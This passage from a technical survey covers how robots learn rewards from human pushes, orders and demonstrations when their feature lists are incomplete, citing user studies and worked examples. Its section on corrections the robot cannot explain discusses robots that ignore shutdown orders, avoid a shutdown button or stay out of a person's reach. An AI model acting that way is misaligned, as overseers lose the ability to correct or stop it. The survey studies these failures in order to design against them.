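| Regret | no significant difference (p = 0.9991) | lower with the gate (p = 0.001) |
| Distance the weights travelled during learning | no significant difference (p = 0.16) | shorter with the gate (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the gate (p = 0.0046). With the degrees of freedom printed for that test, 1 and 7, the p-value would be 0.019, still below the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants did not rate the gated robot significantly better at completing the task (p = 0.35) or at understanding what they wanted (p = 0.46).

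These ratings are to be expected, because in the tasks with a missing feature the person wanted something that neither rule could represent. The gate kept the robot from damaging its existing weights, but a robot without a tilt feature will still hold the next cup at the wrong angle. Bobu and colleagues point out that one push is far too little data to identify the missing feature. The robot can at least use a low β̂ as a signal to ask the person to teach it a new feature.

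The results also come from a narrow setting. The participants were young people from a university campus, most had technical backgrounds, and each task called for correcting only one thing. Twelve people are too few to show that the gate does no harm when the features are complete, although the p-value of 0.9991 suggests that average regret was very similar with and without it.

### The need for labelled pushes

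The gate depends on good calibration. Bobu and colleagues knew E for every recorded push because they had told people what to correct. Nobody provides these labels once a robot is in use, so the designer has to collect them beforehand. Each feature has its own pair of distributions, so any feature the robot learns later needs its own labelled pushes.

The unexplained examples are harder to choose because they have to represent pushes about features that nobody has thought of. In the study, they were pushes about the table, the person's body or the cup's angle, with the relevant feature removed from the robot's list. If people express a preference with quite different pushes, the values of β̂ might also differ, but the studies did not test this.

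Calibration makes the choice of λ unimportant, provided that the robot uses the same λ for the labelled pushes and for new ones, but the choice of ν still matters. The gate is always open if ν is close to zero, because the noise model then spreads its probability too thinly, and also if ν is very large, because the noise model then rules out any noticeable change in the features. Designers have to find a value in between by checking that the weights change for explained pushes and stay the same for unexplained ones. Bobu and colleagues say that they cannot yet automate this.

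The robot also has to find u* by numerical search, and the search can fail if it starts from a bad guess. Bobu and colleagues got reasonable results by starting from a push that does not produce the required features, such as no push at all.

### Pushes that disturb several features at once

Even when the robot's list includes every relevant feature, a person's push rarely changes only the intended one. Someone who pushes a seven-joint arm toward the table will often tilt the cup as well. An earlier remedy is to learn about one feature at a time. *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), a news item from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, introduced this approach to a wider audience. Losey and colleagues assume that each push is meant to change a single feature. They scale the features so that their changes are comparable, and the robot updates only the weight of the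 feature that changed most. If a push changes the table feature by 0.4 and the cup's angle by 0.3, a step size of 0.5 changes the table weight by 0.2 and leaves the angle weight the same. The ordinary rule would also have changed the angle weight by 0.15.

In simulations by Losey and colleagues, a clumsy person who kept pulling the cup toward their own body had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps with the ordinary rule and 3.56 with the one-feature rule. Results with 12 real people were more mixed. When the weights on both the table and the cup's angle started out wrong, the one-feature rule ended with significantly more accurate weights. When only the table weight was wrong, the one-feature rule better preserved the correct weight on the angle but left a larger error in the distance to the table. This is probably because some pushes meant for the table changed the angle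 more, so the robot learned nothing about the table from them. Participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned with the one-feature rule, but they did not use significantly less time or force to correct it.

The one-feature rule does not help when the intended feature is missing, because it always picks a feature from the list. A push away from the person's body that also lowers the arm would still raise the weight on closeness to the table. The gate, by contrast, can reject the push altogether.

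Bobu and colleagues also accounted for accidental changes by computing β̂ separately for each feature. A firm downward push that tilts the cup slightly is an efficient way to approach the table but an inefficient way to tilt the cup, so the robot can learn about the table and ignore the tilt. Computing time grows only linearly with the number of features. Separate estimates also avoid a problem that arises with many features. If u* had to reproduce the changes in all features at once, each added feature would leave fewer alternative pushes. With seven independent features and seven joints, the observed push would usually be the only small one that fits, so every push would look efficient.

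Because the robot treats features separately, it may learn little when someone deliberately corrects two known features with one push, even if those features together explain the push completely. Suppose the push is aimed equally at two features whose most efficient directions are at right angles. Each feature then accounts for half of ‖u‖² = 10, and β̂ is 0.7 for both, compared with 3.5 for the well-aimed push at a single feature.

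### What gating costs with clumsy people

A low β̂ can mean that a feature is missing or that the person pushed badly. If the robot has all the features it needs, it loses a chance to learn each time the gate holds back a push. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, warn that a gated robot may learn nothing from a very clumsy person.

Their own method keeps learning from such pushes but changes the update rule. Before deployment, they simulate people who have various preferences and push the robot with random errors. They then train a neural network to add a correction to the ordinary update, so that as many of the simulated pushes as possible bring the weights closer to the true ones. In effect, the robot learns which preferences are likely and interprets an ambiguous push as expressing one of them.

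Mehta and colleagues compared this method with gating and with the one-feature rule. Twelve people taught a real robot arm three tasks with three or four features, all of which were in the robot's feature set. The new method led to significantly less regret and less time spent on corrections. With the two older rules, some people kept pushing for a long time with little effect, and others gave up after a few tries.

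The comparison favored the new method because the simulated preferences included the correct answers to two of the three tasks. In a simulated driving task, the method's advantage over gating disappeared when people's errors were much larger than those it was trained on. Still, the study shows a drawback of gating that Bobu and colleagues did not find. Bobu's participants corrected one thing in each task, whereas Mehta's had to convey several weights, which is harder with a gate that evaluates each feature separately. Mehta and colleagues did not test any method with a missing feature, the case gating is designed for.

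### Evidence beyond the push itself

Much of the difficulty comes from inferring a person's intention from a single push. The person can remove some of the ambiguity by also saying what they mean. QuickLAP, a method by Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, uses a language model to infer which features a remark refers to, then uses that information to interpret the push.

The person can also change the scene instead of the robot's motion. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, have the robot repeat the same motion while the person moves objects around it. Speed, posture and path length stay fixed, so only the moved object can explain the edit. In one test, a cup stood next to a laptop and only the laptop mattered. When they taught by moving the robot, every model they tried learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood. When they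 moved the laptop instead, one of the models learned a feature close to the true one. Ngui and colleagues produced these examples themselves, so it is unclear how well ordinary users would do. Scene edits also cannot express preferences about the motion itself, such as its speed.

The timing of an intervention may also be informative, but β̂ does not use it. If a person always steps in when the cup comes close to their body, the timing gives a clue that may be missing from the direction of the push. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, studied 876 corrections by 120 people. Comparing the corrected motion with the one it replaced was particularly useful for inferring the person's goal, while comparing earlier and later moments before the intervention worked well for predicting when people would step in. Wang did not test whether timing can reveal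 a missing feature.

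## What the robot should do while a feature is missing

A robot that infers a low β has evidence that its features do not explain the person's input, but it still has to decide what to do. Bobu and colleagues list several policies and identify suitable settings for some of them. Work on shared control and on cautious planning adds two more policies.

| Policy | Rule | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
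| Stop and ask | Ask if the most probable β is below a threshold ε for every θ | Joint tasks in which a pause is cheap |
| Discard the input | Same test, but keep the old weights and carry on | Occasional corrections to a plan that is mostly right |
| Plan for expected reward | Maximize E[θ]·Φ(τ) | Tasks with a sensible prior over θ |
| Weight by confidence | Maximize E[βθ]·Φ(τ) | Input that some weightings explain much better than others |
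| Hand control back | Give the person more control as β falls | Robots that a person steers |
| Avoid the unfamiliar | Maximize the lowest reward under any plausible θ | Tasks in which a mistake costs far more than a detour |

### Asking, discarding and averaging

The robot can use the same test whether it responds by asking the person or by discarding their input, but the consequences of a false alarm differ. If the features were fine and the person was just clumsy, an unnecessary question takes a few seconds, whereas discarding the input loses a valid correction. Bobu and colleagues suggest asking when the person and the robot handle an object together, and discarding when the robot works near someone who intervenes only occasionally.

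If a robot only asks for help, the person has to guess what it lacks. Merker and colleagues have the robot name the feature that earlier demonstrations left unclear. Their user study compares this request with one that gives no context and one made after the robot runs its current behavior. *Asking Smarter Questions* uses the unclear features to correct the robot's prior and to choose comparison questions. Both methods pick from a list of candidate features, so they can repair a poorly taught feature but cannot name a missing one.

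The robot can avoid a yes-or-no decision by planning under its joint belief over θ and β. The full version is a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which θ and β are hidden and the person's actions provide evidence about them. Solving it takes too much computation for realistic tasks. Maximizing the expected reward takes less, and for a linear reward it means planning with the average weights. The gated update for corrections approximates this rule.

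The confidence-weighted rule multiplies each reward by its β before averaging. In the two-path example, suppose θ = (1, 0, 0) with β = 0.1 has a probability of 70%, and θ = (0.8, 0, 0.6) with β = 3 has a probability of 30%. Without the factor β, the average weights are (0.94, 0, 0.18), and the straight path over the laptop scores higher, at −2.60 against −3.00 for the detour. Multiplying by β changes the weights to (0.79, 0, 0.54), and the detour then scores higher, at −2.91 against −3.74 for the straight path.

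If β is equally low for every weighting, however, it is a common factor and doesn't affect which path scores highest. This typically happens when the missing feature resembles none of the known ones. Both rules then rely on the prior, so the robot does what it would have done without the person's input.

### When obedience beats the robot's own estimate

A simpler policy is to follow orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a person who orders the robot to take a particular action at each step. The robot updates its estimate of θ from the order, then takes whichever action the estimate ranks highest, which may or may not be the ordered one. The paper defines obedience as the probability that the robot follows the order, and measures the benefit of independence by the autonomy advantage:

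Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

A robot that always obeys has Δ = 0. If the person sometimes orders a suboptimal action, as in the Boltzmann model, a robot with the right features can do better than obeying by combining the evidence from many orders. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot planning with the posterior mean of θ never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it obeys every order only if the person never errs. When the person errs more often, the robot can eventually gain more over obedience, but this takes longer because each order carries less information.

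These guarantees hold only if the robot's model of the person is correct. In the simulations, each step offered ten actions. The person used ten features, with weights and feature values drawn from standard normal distributions, and β was 0.5 (the paper writes its inverse, 2). When the robot lacked some of the features, it obeyed less often than it should have, and Δ could fall below zero, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. With irrelevant extra features, the robot obeyed more often than with the true model and still reached the maximum advantage.

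The robot can follow an order only if some weighting of its features makes the ordered action the best. Suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weighting ranks the middle action above both others, so the robot will not take it, however often the person orders it. A third feature that distinguishes the middle action would let some weighting explain the order. Adding features can increase the number of orders that some weighting explains, but never reduce it.

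Milli and colleagues propose a test of the robot's feature set. The robot obeys the first ten orders. It fits θ by maximum likelihood to each order separately and checks whether the fitted weights would have led to the ordered action. With the right features, they nearly always should. If the share of matches is below 1 − ε, the robot keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate of θ. In the simulations, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

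The test gets weaker as the robot's feature list grows. With ten actions and nine or more features, each action is the best under some weighting in almost every set of options. A robot with nine of the ten relevant features would therefore pass every time. The test also fits each order separately, so it cannot detect when no single θ explains all ten orders.

### Handing control back to the person

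In shared control, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick or keyboard while the robot infers the goal and adds its own commands. Many of these systems choose from a fixed list of goals. If the person's goal isn't on the list, the robot steers toward the wrong one and the person has to steer against it.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, estimate a separate β̂ for each known goal, based on how far the person's path so far falls short of the best path for that goal. The arm then carries out

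h × person's command + (1 − h) × robot's command, with h = min(1, 1/β̂)

where β̂ is the value for the most likely goal. At β̂ = 4 the person has a quarter of the control, and at β̂ = 1 or below the person has all of it.

The probability of the most likely goal would be a poor substitute for β̂. In one test, the arm followed the best path to a goal that was not on the list. The probability of one of the two listed goals quickly rose to 1 because that goal fit the path less badly than the other. A rule based on that probability would have taken all control away from the person, but β̂ stayed low for both goals, so the person kept control.

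If β̂ is below a threshold for every known goal, the robot asks for demonstrations, learns a neural-network reward from them and adds it to the list. Zurek and colleagues tested this with 11 people, most with technical backgrounds, who steered a simulated arm by keyboard because the pandemic ruled out a physical one. They compared the method with giving no assistance and with an older rule that gives more help as the arm nears the predicted goal.

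With a known goal, the new rule was about as good as the older one and better than no help. The other two tasks were reaching an unknown goal and pouring from a cup, a skill the robot did not know. Before the robot learned these tasks, people needed less effort with the new rule than with the older one (p = 0.0005) and errors were smaller (p = 0.005), but the new rule performed much like no help. After five demonstrations of each task, people needed less effort for both, and their pouring motions became more efficient. Participants rated every method poorly on the unknown tasks until the robot had learned them. Handing control back prevents harmful help but still leaves the person without useful help. The robot can also mistake a known goal for a new one if the operator is extremely erratic.

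Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022), in *SARI*, do without a goal list. Their robot learns to imitate how the person handled earlier tasks. A classifier that distinguishes familiar commands from distorted ones sets the robot's share of control, and the robot retrains between tasks. They also analyze what happens when a person who has always steered to one goal now wants another at a distance d. In one dimension, with an ideal learner, the robot's average share of control is

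s = exp(−d²/2v) / √(2πv)

Here v is the variance of the person's past commands plus the variance of their present commands. On average, the arm settles within s × d × (past variance / v) of the new goal. If s exceeds the maximum share the designer allows, the limit is that maximum times d.

If both sets of commands have a standard deviation of 0.1, distances are in meters and the maximum share is 1, the error is at most about 1 mm when the new goal is 50 cm from the old one. At 30 cm, the error is at most 4.5 cm. At 20 cm, the limit is the full 20 cm, so the arm may go to the old goal. A new goal therefore causes the most trouble when it is close to a familiar one, just as a missing feature is hardest to detect when a known feature changes along with it. In simulations, the limit was close to the actual error for distant goals and too high for nearby ones.

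Newer systems detect possible goals in the scene. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) uses a camera on the gripper, and reports that older methods frustrate users and perform poorly when their list of goals is wrong. *GUIDER* (2026) infers which grasp the person is aiming for and makes the result available to any control policy. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) points out that a robot may recognize a task it cannot carry out, and that a vision-language model's top guess often switches back and forth. These methods make it less likely that an object is missing from the list, but a person may also care about how the arm reaches the object.

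### Avoiding what the designer never considered

A person can also leave something out when writing a reward by hand. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, given the environment the designer had in mind. The probability that a designer with true weights θ writes down the weights w is

P(w | θ) ∝ exp(β θ·Φ_w)

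where Φ_w is the average feature total of a robot that plans with w in the training environment. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over θ. If two weightings lead to the same behavior in training, the written reward cannot distinguish them.

Their test is a grid world in which a robot should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also contain 5% lava, which the designer never thought of. Because the training map has no lava, the weight on lava could not have affected the robot's behavior in training, so the posterior leaves that weight undetermined.

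Expected-reward planning ignores this uncertainty because it uses only the average weight. Suppose each step costs 1 and the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. A four-step path through one lava cell has an expected reward of −4 and a six-step path around it has −6, so the robot drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw samples θ_i from the posterior and maximize the worst case:

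max over τ of min over i of θ_i·Φ(τ)

The path through the lava now scores −14, so the robot goes around. The experiments took the minimum separately at each step. This is more cautious, and it worked better because no single sample had to contain the worst case for every type of terrain.

The worst-case rule depends on where the features' zero point is set. If one of two actions has all its features at zero, the robot chooses that action unless the other is better under every sampled weighting. Moving the zero point can therefore reverse the choice, although it would not affect expected-reward planning. In preliminary tests, measuring features relative to their training averages worked best.

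The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava feature and only 50 sensor readings whose distribution depended on the terrain. All methods did worse when the robot saw only the output of a classifier for dirt, grass and target, which could mislabel lava as a target. So caution works best when the robot's inputs clearly register the hazard. Lava is then a feature with an undetermined weight rather than a missing feature. A robot that can't sense where people sit would not recognize a path past someone's chest as unfamiliar.

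Caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and expect that the robot will have to ask the designer questions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines cautious planning with questions to the designer. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes uncertainty differently, by subtracting two standard deviations from the average value of each action. In its example, one tile's reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10, and the agent goes around it.

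### Corrections the robot cannot explain

A serious drawback of discarding unexplained corrections is that the robot ignores people where its model is worst. For example, someone who pushes the arm away from their chest may be trying to avoid a burn. If the robot has no feature for distance to people, β̂ is likely to be low, and the robot continues with its old plan.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how the same problem can affect an order to shut down. In its example, one action is worth 2 − 52θ and the other is worth 1, and θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The person knows θ, and the robot has to learn it from orders. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign, and the robot computes 2 + 52θ for the first action. It then prefers that action for either value of θ, so no order can change its choice. In half of these cases, or 5% overall, θ is 1 and the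 action is worth −50. Even if the robot takes the better action in the other 95%, the average value is −1.05.

Adding a shutdown button does not help if the robot decides whether to respond to it. If the designer hard-codes the response, the person can order the safe action first and then shut down the robot if it disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But the average is negative again if the robot can take a route on which the button does not work. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down every time. Compensating the robot for the reward it loses works if avoiding the button slightly lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises its reward.

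Carey also criticizes the ten-order test. If a robot's model merges a good and a bad action into one, the robot predicts every order correctly and passes the test, but may then always take the bad action. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from the reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can guarantee all the standard requirements for accepting correction in every environment of a certain class. The paper proposes separate safety rewards that take priority over the task reward.

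Carey's example involves a sign error, but a missing feature can have the same effect. In the three-action example, no weighting of the robot's features makes the ordered action the best. The robot's response to an order or a push should therefore not depend entirely on whether its reward function can explain that order or push.

One reply to the objection is that a robot can obey a correction without generalizing from it. The arm used by Bobu and colleagues partly does this, since it yields to every push and the gate affects only what it learns. But the person has to keep pushing unless the weights change.

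Correcting a robot that only yields can be tiring. In the study of yielding and learning robots by Losey and colleagues, participants rated the robot out of 7, with higher scores meaning it needed less correction. It scored 1.25 when it only yielded and 5.10 when it also learned. However, the learning robot had the feature it needed, so the study shows the burden of a robot that only yields but doesn't show how much learning would help with a feature missing.

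The robot can obey better by changing the rest of its current motion. In *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Losey and O'Malley (2017) let a person's push reshape the path ahead without inferring a reward. In their experiments, people used less effort and the movements were better than with a robot that only yielded. This method works without a feature for what the person cares about, but the correction does not carry over to the next cup.

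The reply also assumes that the person is close enough and strong enough to push, and that the arm yields regardless of its reward. The second assumption could fail if the robot plans ahead for human interventions, because with a wrong reward it might score higher by staying out of reach, much like Carey's robot that avoids the button. An arm lacks that incentive if it yields through a separate low-level controller and its planner does not anticipate pushes. After an unexplained push, such an arm can follow the reshaped path, keep its weights unchanged, and ask the person why they pushed before it fetches the next cup.

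## Telling a missing feature from noise, poor teaching and badly learned features

The person's answer matters because a missing feature is only one reason a robot may fail to explain a push. The person may have pushed clumsily, or the robot may have learned a feature that does not work in this room. A robot that learned a new feature after every unexplained push would end up with duplicate features and features that describe people's mistakes. Other faults leave β̂ high and show up only as weights that make no sense.

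| Cause | What the robot observes | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | Low β̂ for every weighting, or too much weight on a known feature | Teach the feature |
| Clumsy teacher | Low β̂, with errors in all directions | Collect more input |
| Biased teacher | Errors that repeat in one direction | Model the bias |
| Facts that only the person knew | Sensible choices that look poor | Add a sensor or a record |
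| Wrong assumption about the person's options | Wrong weights, often with high β̂ | Correct the assumed options |
| Learned feature that fails in new surroundings | Low β̂ near an object that has moved | Move the feature with the object |
| Poorly taught feature | High β̂, but a listed feature varies widely | Ask about that feature |

### Clumsy and biased teachers

Random errors, such as slips of the hand, are the easiest to deal with because the unexplained parts of the person's pushes point in different directions and average out. A missing feature and a habit are harder to tell apart, since both shift the pushes the same way whenever the same situation comes up. Losey and colleagues simulated a clumsy person who kept pulling the cup toward their own body. A robot cannot tell from the pushes alone whether such a person is clumsy or wants the cup close.

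*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this problem. It models a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. The robot observes only the policy π = p(R). For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, so behavior alone does not rule out any reward.

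In the two-path example, a person who carries the cup straight over the laptop could have θ = (1, 0, 0) and always pick the best path, or have θ = (0.8, 0, 0.6) and always pick the worst. More observations would not help, because the proof already assumes that the robot knows the person's policy perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann add a result by Everitt and colleagues on the possible harm. Whatever policy the robot follows, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest loss of any policy under any reward.

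Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out ones that seem contrived, such as a person who always picks the worst path. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimize instead of maximize gives the same behavior and hardly lengthens the program, so we can't use simplicity to tell a reward from its opposite. Preferring simplicity even favors some useless explanations, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the person happens to do. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than these because it has to describe every human bias, and their formal results depend on a "reasonable" choice of programming language.

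The theorem shows that the robot needs some assumption about how people plan, and that this assumption cannot come from behavior alone. It does not show that reward learning is hopeless, because the planners it allows include implausible ones. The Boltzmann model is one possible assumption about how people plan. By requiring β ≥ 0, it excludes a person who prefers worse options, but it does not separate a habit from a preference, and it treats a systematic bias as either noise or a desire.

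*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) models two specific sources of error, false beliefs and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and infers both together with the preferences. A few actions often fit several explanations, and the model then keeps all of them, much as human observers do. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that a robot that wrongly assumes a person is rational can do worse than if it had kept its prior. If the robot models the person's irrationality correctly, their mistakes give it extra information about the reward.

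Knowing a limit on how badly people perform can also help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes a known limit for each demonstrator and keeps every reward under which the demonstrator stays within it. Applied to a fixed feature list, this method would test for missing features, provided someone supplies the limits. If no weighting of the features keeps every demonstrator within their limit, either the list is incomplete or a limit is too strict.

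The person may also have known something missing from the data. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out that a medical decision can look poor in the records even if it was nearly optimal given what the doctor saw. They developed an algorithm to estimate how much information might be missing, and tested it on navigation tasks, a cancer treatment simulator and intensive care data. The same can happen with a robot arm if the person sees that a cup's lid is loose but the robot has no sensor to detect it.

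### Wrong assumptions about the person's options

The Boltzmann model compares what a person did with what they could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when the robot is wrong about the person's options. In their example, a shopper notices only an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger pack concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

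In the two-path example, suppose a person with θ = (0.8, 0, 0.6) prefers the detour but cannot guide the arm that far, so they demonstrate the straight path. This was their only option, so the demonstration provides no information about their weights. With β = 1, a robot that assumes they could have shown the detour gives the straight path a probability of 73% under θ = (1, 0, 0) and 27% under the true weights. If it starts with even odds, it assigns the wrong weights a probability of 73% after one demonstration and 95% after three. β̂ does not reveal the error because θ = (1, 0, 0) explains the demonstrations perfectly.

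A robot's error about which options a person had is easy to detect if the person does something the robot thought impossible. Freedman and colleagues therefore studied cases in which the robot believes the person's choice was possible but is wrong about the alternatives. They simulated demonstrations in four grid worlds with lava and a goal, and compared the robot with one that knew the true options. The robot tended to be overconfident when it assumed too few options and underconfident when it assumed too many. The median loss was zero in every type of case, so the error often did no harm.

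The average loss was much higher in one type of case, at 2.059, with a maximum of 24.7. In these cases, the best option on the robot's list was not available to the person, and the person had options that the robot did not know about. The person's choice could then be the worst option on the robot's list, and the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. In one run, the person had two bad paths and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot compared it with shorter paths through less lava and concluded that the person liked both lava and long paths.

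Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume too many options rather than too few. This advice is less safe than it sounds, because they drew the options in their main experiments at random. In their more realistic example, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed one more path, which avoided the lava. This extra path was the robot's only error, yet its loss was 0.666. Checking the options with the person, which Freedman and colleagues also propose, would have avoided the error. Adding a feature would not have helped, because the robot would have used it to explain a preference the person did not have.

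### Learned features that fail in new surroundings

A robot can also have the right feature but compute it incorrectly. For example, if the laptop never moved during training, a feature meant to measure distance to the laptop may instead measure distance to that spot on the table. When someone later moves the laptop and pushes the arm away from it, the feature's value does not change, β̂ is low, and the laptop feature seems to be missing.

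Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a test for this case. After an unexplained push, the robot works out how far the object has moved:

Δ = old position − new position

It then shifts both its planned path and the corrected path by Δ, so that they run past the object's old position, where the robot learned its features. For each feature, it looks for the smallest push u*_Δ that would have changed the feature as much as the person's push did on the shifted paths. The confidence estimator from the gated update then becomes

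β̂_Δ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*_Δ‖²))

If β̂_Δ is high for some feature, that feature belongs to the object that moved. From then on, when its hand is near the object's new position, the robot shifts the hand's coordinates by Δ and uses the feature value it learned there. It also recalculates β̂ for the original push and updates its weights. If β̂_Δ is low for every feature, the robot concludes that a feature is missing and asks the person to teach it.

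Lourenço and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated seven-joint arm with a laptop and a vase. The person pushes the arm away from the laptop's new position, where both learned features are zero before and after the push. On the shifted paths, the laptop feature, which the paper treats as a cost, falls from 20.13 to 18.6, while the vase feature stays at zero. For the vase, the smallest equivalent push is no push, which gives β̂_Δ = 0.35 with k = 7, λ = 1 and ‖u‖² = 10. For the laptop, the smallest equivalent push is the person's own push, so the denominator is zero and β̂_Δ has no upper limit. The method correctly identifies the laptop feature as the one that should move with the laptop.

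This is a single worked example, without a user study or an error rate. The method assumes that each push concerns only one feature and that the robot knows which object moved, although the robot could try several values of Δ. A designer still has to decide what counts as a high β̂_Δ. The diagnosis could be wrong if, for example, a person sits down behind the laptop's new position and pushes the arm away from themselves. The shifted laptop feature may explain that push well, and the robot would then not learn about distance to people.

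If the robot encounters a new object, such as a phone, it can test whether an existing feature explains pushes near the phone. If one does, the robot can copy that feature for the phone. The method does not cover features the robot learned incorrectly from too little data. Lourenço and colleagues also leave open how to tell an incomplete feature set from a wrong Boltzmann model, the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe in general terms.

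### One β for each feature

A feature can be on the list, and the robot can compute it correctly, but the person's input may still say little about it. Keeping a cup upright, low and away from a laptop all at once is hard, so the person may neglect the laptop even though they care about it. Merker and colleagues represent this by giving each feature its own β:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ β_i θ_i Φ_i(τ))

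A high β_i means the person consistently attends to feature i, and β_i = 0 means they ignore it while demonstrating. As with a single β, only the product β_i θ_i affects the probability, so the demonstrations look the same whether the person does not care about the laptop (θ_i = 0) or cares but does not attend to it (β_i = 0).

A single β for all features does not reveal that a person ignored one of them while demonstrating. Suppose the person weights four features equally, θ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with β = 1, but ignores the last one. Weights of (0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0) and β = 0.87 fit the demonstrations perfectly, so the robot can learn the wrong weight for the last feature while its confidence, β, stays nearly as high.

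Merker and colleagues look instead at how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If the person tries to keep the cup upright, its angle will be about the same every time. If they do not think about the laptop, the distance to it will vary with the arm's path.

A variance that is large for one feature may be small for another, so the robot needs a reference for each feature. For every subset of the features, Merker and colleagues simulate a person who attends to exactly that subset, with β_i = 80 for those features and 0 for the others. Each simulated person gives 20 demonstrations, from which the researchers repeatedly draw ten and compute the variances. They then fit two chi-squared distributions for each feature, one for when the person attended to it and one for when the person did not.

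Given real demonstrations, the robot computes the probability of each possible set of neglected features and picks the most likely set. Suppose the observed laptop variance is four times as likely if the person neglected the laptop, the observed variance in the cup's angle is ten times as likely if they attended to the angle, and all sets are equally likely beforehand. The probability that they neglected only the laptop is then 0.8 × 0.91 = 73%, compared with 18% for neither and 7% for both. In the full method, a language model first removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task.

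The variance test can miss a poorly taught feature. If the laptop was in a far corner during all the demonstrations, the distance to it may have varied little because of the layout. The test would then count the laptop as attended to, although the demonstrations contain little information about it.

### Asking for new demonstrations

Once the robot has identified the neglected features, it names them in a fixed sentence and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them. It then fits a single set of weights θ to the old and new demonstrations together. For the old demonstrations, β is low for the neglected features and high for the others, and for the new ones this is reversed. Without these different β values, the robot would treat the old, careless handling of the laptop as evidence about what the person wants.

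Merker and colleagues first tested this with a simulated seven-joint arm and four features: distance to a laptop, height above the table, distance to a person and the angle of the cup. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five targeted ones. They calculated normalized reward by taking the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest, averaging their true reward, and rescaling that average so that the worst available trajectory scores 0 and the best scores 1.

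When the teacher neglected one feature, the method did better than asking about random features in all four cases. The score started high in the table case because trajectories that were good on the other three features tended to be good on the table feature too. The method also did better for all six pairs of neglected features, though by varying amounts. It still worked after the researchers added four irrelevant features, such as distance to an apple, which the language model had to filter out. The simulated teachers followed the same model of attention used to build the reference distributions, which favored the variance test.

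Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations in the first, showed what it had learned before asking in the second, and named the neglected feature in the third. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks, one about distance to a person and one about distance to the laptop.

| Request | Change in normalized reward |
|---|---|
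| No guidance | −0.018 |
| After watching the robot | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature raised the score compared with each of the other two requests. Both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gain was about 0.02, and about 0.04 over no guidance. Naming the feature had no significant effect on workload, and only five of the twelve participants preferred it.

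Much of the gain came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues fitted the same demonstrations without separate values of β, naming the feature changed the score by −0.017, about the same as the other requests. When they used the separate values in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. But a robot that has not named a feature has no grounds for using those values, because it cannot tell which feature the person is focusing on. The explanation therefore helps partly because the robot can use it to interpret the response.

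The explanation also changed what people did, but not quite as intended. They controlled the other features less tightly, while their average distance from the named object barely increased, from 0.412 without guidance to 0.418 in the task about the person and from 0.378 to 0.380 in the task about the laptop. The request to focus on "distance to the laptop" was also ambiguous, because some participants demonstrated a safe working distance while others moved as far away as they could.

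The study also did not test the whole method, because the researchers always supplied the correct diagnosis. A robot that had to rely on the variance test could do worse. The researchers also told participants to care about all four features, so the results do not show whether the request can distinguish a person who neglected a feature from one who is indifferent to it.

### Asking for comparisons instead

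New demonstrations require the person to repeat what they found difficult. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same three researchers have the robot show the person two trajectories and ask which one they prefer. The usual approach starts from the distribution over weights that the demonstrations produced. If that distribution is wrong about the laptop, the first few answers only correct it.

The paper summarizes the distribution as a bell curve and changes it in three ways, depending on the diagnosis:

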